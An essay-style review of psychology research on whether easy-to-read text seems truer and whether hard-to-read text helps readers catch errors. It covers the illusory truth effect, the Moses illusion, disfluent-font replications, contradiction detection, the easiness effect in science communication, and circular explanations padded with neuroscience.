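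In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 little-known rhyming proverbs and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one of the rhyming words with a synonym. "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten proverbs that rhymed and twenty that didn't. They rated on nine-point scales how easy each was to understand and how accurately it described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, compared with 5.15 and 5.33 for the two altered versions. All 60 students said no when asked afterwards whether rhyming sayings are more accurate.

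In a second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found the effect again, but it shrank when they cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. They suggested that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process and that people mistake this ease for conviction. Their earlier data don't fit this explanation well, since the students in 1999 had rated all three versions equally easy to understand. The nine-point scale may have been too coarse to detect a difference, or ease may not be the reason for the effect. A proverb that has lost its rhyme may no longer sound like a proverb, which would give people who trust traditional sayings less reason to believe it.

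Later evidence on rhyme is mixed. *Rhyme as reason* (2023), a conference abstract, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people rated couplets as more meaningful when they rhymed, but did not generally read them more easily. Differences in how long people spent on the rhyme words accounted for part of the effect on ratings. Because people rated meaning rather than truth, the experiment is at best a partial replication of the earlier finding about truth.

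Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people also judge statements truer when they are worded concretely rather than abstractly. This effect is harder to interpret than that of colour, because concrete wording may be easier to picture but can also make the claim more definite. Making the wording more concrete may therefore change how explicit a statement is as well as how fluent it is.

### Why would ease seem like truth?

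Repetition makes statements easier to process. In Unkelbach and colleagues' experiment, the 18 participants took about 2.7 seconds to judge a repeated statement and 3.6 seconds to judge a new one. Psychologists disagree about why that ease makes a statement seem truer.

Unkelbach thinks that people have learned to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, as they would if true statements were usually easier to process than false ones. People similarly treat converging lines on paper as a sign of depth. They still see depth when they know the paper is flat, though they don't have to act on what they see. It is plausible, though a separate question, that ease goes with truth outside the laboratory. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, points out that material is easier to process when it is coherent and fits what a person already knows, and both are reasonable grounds for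 believing something.

Schwarz thinks people notice that something feels easy to process but not why it does. He cites an experiment in which people expected an exercise routine to be harder when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

A second account is that easy statements seem truer because they feel familiar. When a word is easy to see, people are more likely to wrongly believe they have seen it before. Readers could similarly mistake an easy statement for one they have heard before, and count that as evidence for it. Statements rated as more familiar also tend to be rated as truer, even when they have not been repeated. This account and Unkelbach's predict the same result in most experiments, so it is hard to choose between them.

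Easy processing also feels pleasant, and people may mistake that feeling for a sign of truth. Unkelbach and colleagues tested this with invented, false statements, each written in a happy and an unhappy version. For example, one version said that over 100 climbers a year succeeded on a mountain called Chunasla, and the other said that over 100 a year died there. The 43 participants whose answers they analysed gave the happy versions an average truth rating of 54 out of 100 and the unhappy ones 53, which is not a reliable difference. Individual participants did tend to give slightly higher truth ratings to statements they felt better about. But in the repetition experiment, a second showing raised truth ratings equally for happy and unhappy statements, so a pleasant message at least doesn't add to the effect of repetition.

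In the second experiment of *Is it all about the feeling?* (2021), by contrast, the effect of repetition shrank when people had another explanation for changes in how they felt. The paper presents this as strong evidence that feelings cause the effect. The result may not be conclusive, though, because people told to discount their feelings could be discounting the feeling of ease as well as the pleasure.

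Ye and colleagues describe a newer theory that relies less on feelings. In this theory, a statement seems true if its terms connect coherently in the reader's memory, and reading it once strengthens those connections. That would explain why reading a statement also makes a paraphrase of it seem truer. The theory doesn't obviously explain why colour should matter, but if Aktepe and Heck are right, colour may have little effect.

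### Training people to distrust ease

If people have learned to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this in 2007 by training people on false statements in easy-to-read colours and true statements in harder-to-read ones. After this training, people judged statements that were easy to process to be false.

Participants seem to have learned something about ease in general, rather than only a rule about colours. In one of the experiments that Vogel and colleagues describe, the test after the training used repetition instead of contrast, and participants judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones. Repeated statements and brightly printed ones have little in common except that both are easy to read.

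Silva and colleagues found a limit to this in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015). They gave people similar training with colour, but varied both colour and repetition in the test, so that a statement could be repeated and hard to read, or new and easy to read. People distrusted the legible statements but still believed the repeated ones. In another experiment, the link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when people were trained with repetition than with colour.

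The two results are compatible. People may apply what they have learned about one kind of ease to another when they have nothing else to judge by, but distinguish between the two when they can compare them. This gives us less reason to expect that a reader who has learned to distrust one kind of ease, such as that of advertising slogans, will be equally wary of other kinds.

Instructions can also reverse the effect. When Unkelbach and colleagues told one group that all the earlier statements were false, the group accepted only 15 to 19 per cent of the repeated neutral statements, compared with 55 to 61 per cent of the new ones. Participants could have done this without relying on a feeling of ease, by remembering that they had seen a statement and concluding that it was false.

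### When readers have nothing to check

Researchers usually choose statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, because people who know where a city is won't be swayed much by the colour of a statement about it. But d′ then starts near zero, as it did in the table, and can't fall much further. Such experiments can therefore show how ready people are to believe something they can't judge, but not whether ease stops them from catching an error they would otherwise have caught.

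A few experiments use statements whose truth people can judge. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (2023), participants rated true items as much more accurate than false ones, and this difference was about ten times the effect of repetition. Repetition raised the ratings of both, and the gap between them did not change reliably. This is better evidence that repetition doesn't affect people's ability to tell true from false, because these participants had that ability to begin with and it could have declined. Ye and colleagues also cite studies in which repetition swayed even people who knew the relevant facts, though it did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

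Even these items are single claims, with no argument to follow. In an explanation, the same ease might help a reader get far enough into the argument to see that it fails. Also, if ease matters mainly when it differs from what came just before, as the experiments on change suggest, a text that is easy to read throughout may gain less credibility from that ease than one easy sentence among several hard ones.

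The size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on what people do when they first encounter a statement. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants had only read or heard the statements the first time, and 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when they had judged whether each one was true. One explanation is that judging a statement makes people draw on what they know, so they later rely less on how easy it is to process, although this protection seems to wear off after about two days. These participants judged the statements because an experimenter asked them to, whereas Nguyen was worried about readers who aren't asked to.

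## Do people catch more errors when a text is hard to read?

If people tend to believe what is easy to read, they might check a text more carefully when it is hard to read. Some psychologists expect this. They think a reader who struggles with a faint font may decide that the subject itself is difficult or unfamiliar, distrust her first answer and think again. If so, a publisher could improve readers' judgement by changing the font.

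To test this, researchers need errors that people know enough to catch but often miss. Most experiments on whether claims seem truer when they are easier to process use obscure trivia instead.

### The Moses illusion

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" In the Bible, it was Noah who took the animals, so the question has no correct answer. They asked four such questions and warned participants that some might be unanswerable. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants still answered 52.3 per cent of these distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, although they knew the relevant facts. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It disappears when the wrong name has nothing to do with the story, as in "Nixon took two animals of each kind on the Ark".

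*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes experiments by Reder and Kusbit that count against three explanations for why people miss a wrong name in a question: they notice it but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant, they skip over the name, or they can't recall the right one quickly enough. People who had to ignore small errors and answer the gist were faster and more accurate than people who had to report the errors, the reverse of what we would expect if people were just being polite. People who missed a wrong name had spent at least as long reading it as people who caught it. Studying the true facts beforehand made people better at answering the questions but no better at noticing the distortions.

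Reder and Kusbit concluded that people compare a question with their memory only loosely, and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses fits fairly well in a question about Noah, since both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God. Loose matching is usually sensible, because people rarely word a question the way the listener learned the fact. But a reader who knows the fact that would expose an error, and is thinking about the right subject, can still miss the error by not comparing the text closely enough with what they know.

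The illusion is hard to remove. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students multiple-choice questions that always included "can't say" as an option. The students answered 49 per cent of the distorted questions as if they were normal. They chose "can't say" for 39 per cent of the distorted questions and 11 per cent of the undistorted ones. They probably missed some errors because they didn't know the facts, since people in a separate test knew only about 70 per cent of them. In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

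### Moses in a hard font

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether a hard-to-read font would help. They gave 32 students two questions, printed either in black Arial or in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting, in grey. One was the Moses question. The other was an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. They told the students to write "can't say" if a question had no correct answer when taken literally. A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced Moses with "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" (It was Jonah.)

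| Answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| "Two" to the Moses question (wrong) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| "Can't say" to the Moses question (right) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| "Switzerland", first experiment (right) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| "Whale" or "fish" to the Joshua question (wrong) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| "Can't say" to the Joshua question (right) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
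| "Switzerland", second experiment (right) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The hard font reduced wrong answers to the Moses question, but in the same experiment it reduced right answers to the Swiss question by exactly as much. Song and Schwarz think the hard font made students less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, which helped when that answer was wrong and hurt when it was right.

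General caution would produce that result. If we count a student as accepting a question when she gives the obvious answer, acceptance of both the sound question and the distorted one fell from 88 to 53 per cent in the first experiment. Sensitivity (d′) was zero with either font, and only the criterion (c) rose. In the second experiment, acceptance fell more for the distorted question, which would mean a somewhat higher d′, but with 30 students in each group the difference could easily be chance. These figures are only a rough guide, since the two questions were about different subjects and each student answered just one of each.

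More students wrote "can't say" to the distorted questions when the font was hard, and nobody in either experiment wrote it to the Swiss question. This suggests that the hard font helped students find real errors without making them imagine others, but the Swiss question is a weak test of that because nothing in it looks like a trick. A fairer control would be the ark question with the correct name, Noah, which a suspicious reader might still doubt.

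The effect may not be real. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. With the normal font, 69 per cent answered "two", and with the hard font, 66 per cent did. That difference is well within chance and far smaller than the 35 points in the original experiment. This time, nobody warned participants that some questions might be faulty, so a hard font might still help readers who are already looking for errors, though most readers aren't.

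### Hard fonts and reasoning problems

The best-known evidence that hard-to-read fonts help people catch errors comes from a 2007 paper by Adam Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Students who read the problems in small, grey italics solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

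Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard font to 0.05 more, so any real benefit is likely to be tiny. Only the original experiment found a significant improvement.

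That improvement came entirely from one problem, which asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard font solved it, compared with four of the 20 with the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the original result would not have been statistically significant. The hard font gave no advantage on the bat-and-ball problem, even in the original experiment.

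Alter and two colleagues later suggested that hard fonts help only people who are able enough to benefit from thinking longer. To test this, Meyer and colleagues told people after their first attempt that the tempting answers were wrong, then let them try again. The 2,145 people who then solved all three problems clearly had the ability, yet on their first attempt they had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one.

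These results also count against the idea that a hard font makes people more cautious. On every problem in the test, the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, so anything that made capable people doubt their first answers should have raised their scores, even if it made them doubt right answers just as much. In the four experiments that recorded times, people took about 53 seconds with the hard font and 50 with the normal one. They may have spent the extra three seconds making out the letters.

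Meyer and colleagues did find a faint sign of caution when they asked people to bet on American football games in which the favourite had to win by a set number of points. Most people back the favourite, although favourites have historically been no more likely than their opponents to beat the set margin. Among about 12,400 participants, the hard-to-read font lowered the share who backed the favourite from 61.5 to 60 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, it may have arisen because some people answered at random when the question was hard to read, which would move the figure towards 50 per cent.

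Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether the need for arithmetic was stopping hard-to-read fonts from helping. They gave 310 people the usual problems and verbal ones that needed no math. The hard-to-read font didn't help with either kind, regardless of how good people were with numbers. In a second experiment with 311 people, simply telling them to pay attention and reflect substantially increased the number of verbal problems they solved. So careful thought helps with such problems, but a hard-to-read font doesn't seem to prompt it.

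Alter's paper also included an experiment in which 41 people judged logical arguments more accurately in a hard-to-read font. According to the economist Jason Collins in *The study that just won't die* (2025), a large replication project called Many Labs 2 repeated this experiment and found no effect. Collins wrote his post because the *Harvard Business Review* had just recommended that designers of AI transcription tools use hard-to-read fonts to help people find and correct errors.

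### When there is noise in the room

Hard-to-read fonts may help a little when people are distracted. In *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018) gave 64 people puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "sun" for "dress", "dial" and "flower". The font made no difference in quiet, but when a recorded story played through headphones, people given the hard font solved more puzzles than people given the easy one.

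The evidence for this is weak. The difference under noise was borderline significant, and the font's effect wasn't reliably larger in noise than in quiet. But Ball and colleagues cite earlier research in which background speech made proofreaders miss errors of meaning, and a hard-to-read font removed this effect. They suggest that the effort of reading keeps people's attention on the page. If they are right, a hard-to-read font offsets the distraction of noise but doesn't help readers in a quiet room.

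### Judging whether an argument is valid

None of these experiments is a good measure of whether people can tell when something is wrong and when it isn't. The reasoning problems all invite a wrong first answer, and Song and Schwarz used only one question without an error. Trippas and colleagues' experiment on judgements of validity comes closer.

They gave 76 psychology students 64 syllogisms each. A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion, and the students had to assume that the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Half of the arguments were valid. Half of the valid ones and half of the invalid ones had believable conclusions, and the rest had unbelievable ones. This matters because people tend to accept an argument when they like its conclusion. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid,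 although its conclusion is false. "All roses are plants; some plants have thorns; so some roses have thorns" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. (The arguments in the experiment were more complicated than these.)

Half of the students read the arguments in large, bold black type, and the others in small, light grey Brush Script. The students also rated their confidence in each answer, so Trippas and colleagues could calculate a version of d′ that does not assume equal variance.

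Legible print helped people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Sensitivity was 0.92 with the easy font and 0.51 with the hard one. A student picking the valid argument from a pair would therefore be right about 74 per cent of the time with the easy font and 64 per cent with the hard one.

The students were no readier to accept arguments in the easy font than in the hard one. Averaged over believable and unbelievable conclusions, the criterion was about −0.22 with the easy font and −0.27 with the hard one. Students were readier to accept arguments with believable conclusions, but about equally so in both fonts.

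The easy font helped stronger and weaker reasoners alike. Trippas and colleagues divided the students by their scores on a short intelligence test. Sensitivity was 1.35 with the easy font and 0.81 with the hard one in the higher-scoring group, and 0.60 and 0.21 in the lower-scoring group.

The upper group's response to unbelievable conclusions fits the idea of a warning sign better than any result with fonts. With easy print, these students judged arguments with unbelievable conclusions better (1.48) than arguments with believable ones (1.00), possibly because doubting the conclusion made them look harder for a flaw. With hard print, the two scores were almost the same (0.76 and 0.74). Trippas and colleagues suggest that reading the hard font used up mental effort that the students would otherwise have spent on the argument. On this account, an odd claim can prompt a capable reader to think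 carefully, but only if she has attention to spare.

This is one experiment, and the statistical evidence for a difference between the fonts is only moderate. Meyer and colleagues count one other experiment in which a hard font improved people's judgement of syllogisms and three in which it didn't. This is too little evidence to conclude that hard fonts generally harm reasoning, but the experiment best designed to separate sensitivity from acceptance found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

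### Drawing attention to the false word

A writer can also change the error's position in the sentence without changing the print. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the front. Participants read "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and judged whether it was true or false. They missed the error in 26.5 per cent of answers, about half the rate for the questions.

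We can't credit the new word order with all of the improvement, because Erickson and Mattson also changed the task. People who have to say how many animals there were are looking for a number and treat the name as background, while people who have to judge whether a sentence is true have a reason to check all of it.

In 1988, Bredart and Modolo had people judge sentences that differed only in emphasis. One version began, "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind", and the other, "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took". The first asserts who took the animals, while the second takes it for granted that Moses took them and asserts how many. According to Kamas and colleagues, people rejected the sentence more often when it emphasised Moses. Bredart and Docquier found a similar effect a year later when they printed MOSES in capitals. Baker and Wagner found that people more often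 missed a false detail when the grammar presented it as something already known.

But a person who reads "It was Moses who" may suspect a trick and also reject the correct "It was Noah who" more often. Kamas and colleagues argue that emphasis makes people more likely to call any sentence distorted without making them better at finding distortions.

In the first experiment by Kamas and colleagues, students studied the true facts before answering the questions. Some facts had the name in capitals, as in "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark", while others had the answer in capitals (TWO) or no capitals. Students later missed 24 per cent of the distorted questions after studying the name in capitals, 33 per cent after studying the answer in capitals, and 29 per cent after seeing no capitals. They also called slightly more of the undistorted questions distorted after studying the name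 in capitals (4 per cent compared with 3). On a measure of sensitivity where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.90 with the name in capitals, 0.87 with the answer in capitals and 0.89 with no capitals, and these differences were not reliable.

But the shift in readiness to call a question distorted wasn't quite reliable either, so this experiment alone can't show that emphasis changes caution rather than sensitivity. False alarms occurred only 3 or 4 per cent of the time, which makes small changes hard to measure. The capitals were also in the facts students had studied, not in the questions they judged, so we can learn little from the result about emphasis in a sentence that contains the false word.

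If emphasis does help people find errors, it would matter for explanations, which usually take some things for granted. "The warmth we gain by moving nearer the Sun in June ripens the wheat" is mainly about wheat, so a reader may accept the mistake about the Sun without considering it. "It is by moving nearer the Sun that we gain warmth in June" has the same mistake as its main point. Both sentences are easy to read, but a reader who knows that June is winter in Australia has a better chance of objecting to the second.

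## What leads readers to accept a bad explanation, ease or obscurity?

The error in the Moses question is a single wrong name. An explanation may be several paragraphs long and get every name right, but still fail because it contradicts itself or only restates what it was meant to explain. Psychologists have found people accepting such explanations both when the text was easy to read and when it was nearly unintelligible.

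### Contradictions in texts that readers say they understood

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students short texts on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. They told the students that a text might contradict itself, took them through a practice text with two contradictions, and asked them to write down the numbers of any sentences that contradicted each other. After each text, the students rated how well they had understood it from 1 to 4.

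The contradictory sentences were always the last two. In the text on politics, one sentence said that voters kept switching parties and candidates. The next said that confusion may discourage people from taking part in politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". In another version, the last sentence referred to "this stability" as if the text had already established it. Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and others read two introductory paragraphs first.

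| Text | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, presented as established | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph, presented as new | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs, presented as established | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs, presented as new | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

Each student also read a text without a contradiction, so the results give a rough value for d′. Students wrongly reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of 15 per cent of the sound one-paragraph texts and 19 per cent of the sound three-paragraph ones. For both kinds of contradiction combined, d′ was about 1.8 for one paragraph and 0.9 for three. Repetition makes people accept more statements, whether true or false, but the two extra paragraphs of introduction made these readers worse at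 telling sound texts from unsound ones. Those paragraphs were much shorter than the quarto volume Whately thought it took to hide a fallacy.

Students missed more contradictions when the last sentence presented them as new information. This seems to be the opposite of Baker and Wagner's finding that people miss false details when the grammar presents them as already known. The difference may be where readers would have to look to find the error. The phrase "this stability" refers to the previous sentence, and a student who checks that sentence finds voters switching sides. A false detail about the outside world, mentioned in passing, doesn't refer readers to another part of the text. The new conclusions also came with their own reason, so each sentence made sense by itself.

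Students' ratings of their own understanding gave little indication of whether they had missed the contradiction. Across the four groups, students rated their understanding 3 or 4 in 80 per cent of the cases where they caught the contradiction and in 68 per cent of the cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers don't monitor their understanding closely, but assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as coming across an unfamiliar technical term. A contradiction in ordinary words may never make them question that assumption.

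Knowing the subject may not help readers judge how well they have understood a text. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students of physics and music theory read 16 texts from the two fields and say how confident they were that they could check inferences from each. The more courses students had taken in a field, the less their confidence in its texts matched their later scores. They seem to have based their confidence on whether the text was in their field rather than on how well they had understood it.

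In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch used a recall task to test what happens to a contradiction in the reader's mind. One of their paragraphs said that superconductivity had so far been achieved only by cooling materials to near absolute zero, and a few sentences later that it had been achieved by heating them. Many readers didn't notice the contradiction. Afterwards, these readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or had made up an explanation that removed the conflict. Otero and Kintsch think such readers hold too firmly to the overall interpretation they have already formed, and drop what doesn't fit.

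Readers can also miss a wrong word because it fits the story. In 1993, Barton and Sanford described a plane that crashes on the border between France and Spain, and asked where the authorities should bury the survivors. Many people answered without objecting that survivors are alive. They were more likely to object when the accident involved a bicycle, which doesn't bring survivors to mind. People missed the contradictory phrase "surviving dead" even more often than "survivors". *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011) reports that the difficulty of detecting such an anomaly depends on how well the word fits its general context.

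Richter and Singer (2017) see readers as less passive than this, describing comprehension as including a continuous check of whether a message is accurate and consistent. But this check doesn't guarantee that the reader notices a problem. In one experiment reported in *Text validation*, people asked to judge whether sentences were consistent missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When another experiment turned the same sentences into direct questions, people used the facts they had taken in and did as well on the inconsistent sentences as on the consistent ones.

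This is some of the best evidence that an easy text can keep readers from noticing a fault they are able to find. But none of these experiments made the same contradiction harder to read, so we can't conclude that a harder text would have helped. *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, an older study of schoolchildren, suggests that explicitness does help. The children noticed contradictions more often when the text stated both sides than when they had to infer one, although even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies.

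### Simplified science

Simpler wording might also mislead people about how well they can judge a claim. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers short arguments for invented medical claims, half of them full of technical terms and half using everyday words instead. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and felt less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. As with the obscure trivia, though, readers had little to check the invented claims against.

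A second experiment, described in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017), used real articles. In it, 73 Germans imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked them whether some claim was true, for instance that chillies lower blood pressure. They read two articles from popular sources, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and two digests written for experts. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles, and were less inclined to consult an expert after reading them. A columnist writing in Chemistry World (*Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*) thought a sample of 73 too small to justify alarm. A tabloid may also leave out doubts that a digest for doctors would mention, which would give readers some reason to be more confident.

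A later experiment comes closer to mixing true and false claims. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, selected 43 students who firmly believed that people cause climate change. Each student read four texts. Two gave a human cause, methane emissions or deforestation, and two gave a natural one, solar cycles or changes in the Earth's orbit. Climate scientists would accept the two human factors as major causes of the current warming and reject the two natural ones. In each pair, one text was easy to read and the other was full of technical terms and abbreviations. The students rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 7, before and after reading.

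| Cause and wording | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | +0.05 |
| Human, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | −0.51 |
| Natural, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | +0.53 |
| Natural, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | +0.07 |

Scharrer and colleagues compared the ratings made after reading. Agreement was reliably higher with easy wording for the human causes but not for the natural ones, so they concluded that easy wording increases agreement only with claims people already believe. If that is right, plain wording made these students better at separating true claims from false ones. But the statistical test for the difference was only marginal (p = .066), and the comparison leaves out the ratings made before reading. The students already agreed slightly more with the human causes they were about to read about in easy wording, which can only be chance. Measured as a change from those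 earlier ratings, agreement rose about half a point more with easy wording than with difficult wording for true and false claims alike, which fits the familiar pattern of readers accepting more of everything.

The students' other ratings support the conclusion better. When a text agreed with them, they found its author much more credible if the text was easy than if it was difficult (5.40 against 3.95). When it disagreed with them, ease made little difference (3.26 against 3.02). Their trust in their own judgement followed the same pattern. Even a simply written text may remind readers how little they know if it contradicts what they believe.

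Warnings have done little to remove the easiness effect. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reports an experiment in which 179 students watched four animated summaries of psychology papers, in either plain or academic language. Those who heard the plain versions rated the research as more trustworthy (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and were more confident that they could evaluate it (3.52 against 3.11), though both confidence averages were below the middle of the scale. About half of the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about the easiness effect and how to resist it, but this made no reliable difference to any of these ratings. In earlier studies reviewed in the paper, people relied somewhat less on simplified texts after learning that a topic was complex or disputed, but the effect didn't disappear.

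Two of the largest experiments found no easiness effect on their main measures. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, asked 1,467 lay readers to judge four short summaries each. A more scientific style raised trust in the text and its author, but easier language had no effect. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and did not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon, including overconfidence. Avoiding jargon did make the author seem more honest and well-meaning. Both experiments were many times larger than the early ones, so the easiness effect is probably smaller or more dependent on the text than the early researchers thought.

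Calling the extra confidence a bias also assumes that it is unwarranted. *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* reports that average confidence was 62 per cent for abstracts in an accessible style and 49 per cent for those in the traditional style. Understanding rose as well, and readers who understand more ought to be more confident. To show overconfidence, researchers would have to find confidence rising faster than readers' success at telling good research from bad. The usual measures of the easiness effect (agreement, trust and the wish to ask an expert) can't show that.

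A 2013 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues compared students' confidence with their performance. Students watched a video of about a minute in which a lecturer explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke without notes. In the other, she read the same script haltingly, hunched over her notes. Students who saw the smooth lecturer expected to remember nearly half of the explanation, while those who saw the halting one expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups remembered about a quarter. Because the explanation was true, the students who saw the smooth lecturer overestimated their memory but did not accept a false claim.

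### Nonsense from an impressive speaker

The most famous demonstration of what a good speaker can get away with combined smooth delivery with obscure content. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They had coached him to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and non sequiturs, and to deliver it with warmth and jokes. Two more groups watched a recording, bringing the total audience to 55. One person claimed to have read his publications, and more than eight in ten people in every group said he had stimulated their thinking.

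The experiment included no sensible lecture for comparison, so it can't show whether the nonsense raised Dr Fox's ratings or merely failed to lower them. The questionnaire also asked mostly about style. In 2014, Peer and Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students, who gave it similarly high ratings. These students enjoyed the charming speaker, but when Peer and Babad asked them directly whether they had learned anything, they said they hadn't.

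The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber thinks that with some authors the obscurity itself attracts esteem. In his essay *The Guru Effect* (2010), he writes that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In ordinary conversation, he explains, listeners make an effort to interpret a remark because they expect it to be worth the trouble. If a remark is hard to follow and the speaker has no special standing, they soon give up. If they already believe that he is a great thinker, they can attribute the difficulty to a thought too deep for simpler words. So they keep trying, and they suppose that he meant something better than whatever meaning they eventually find.

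The esteem then spreads through a group. Admirers compare their interpretations, and each takes the others' devotion as evidence that there is something to find in the text. This can happen even if none of them understands it. Sperber calls this a runaway process. Each step is fairly reasonable, since some difficult books are worth the effort and a beginner has few ways of telling which.

Sperber ran no experiment, but a large study has tested one part of his argument. In 2022, Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless passages of New Age prose, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the gibberish more credible when it came from the scientist, although the difference was smaller among religious people. So a speaker's standing affects how credible people find a passage that they can't have understood. The experiment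 included no plainly worded passages, so it can't show that obscurity added to the credibility.

In 2015, Pennycook and colleagues asked 280 students to rate the profundity of nonsense sentences that were not attributed to any speaker, from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that string together fashionable words at random. The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27 per cent of the students gave an average of 3 or higher. Such ratings could also come from people who rate everything generously, so a later study added real motivational sayings and measured how much higher each person rated them than the nonsense. On average, people rated the real sayings higher, but the size of the difference varied from person to person.

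The sentences Pennycook's students rated are easy to read. They are short and grammatical, and every word is familiar. They read smoothly without saying anything explicit, which is how Campbell thought nonsense usually escaped notice. But the students were rating profundity, and someone can find a sentence profound, as she might a line of a song, without believing anything in particular because of it.

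### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested the effect of obscure details in explanations. They described 18 findings from psychology and followed each with a good or a bad explanation. The bad ones were circular. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic. Eighty-one people without training in the field rated how satisfying they found the explanations on a scale from −3 to 3.

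| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding neuroscience raised satisfaction ratings a great deal for the circular explanations and hardly at all for the good ones, so the gap between them fell from 1.59 points to 0.74. If satisfaction ratings track acceptance, the neuroscience made readers less able to tell good explanations from bad ones, which is what people who distrust obscure language fear.

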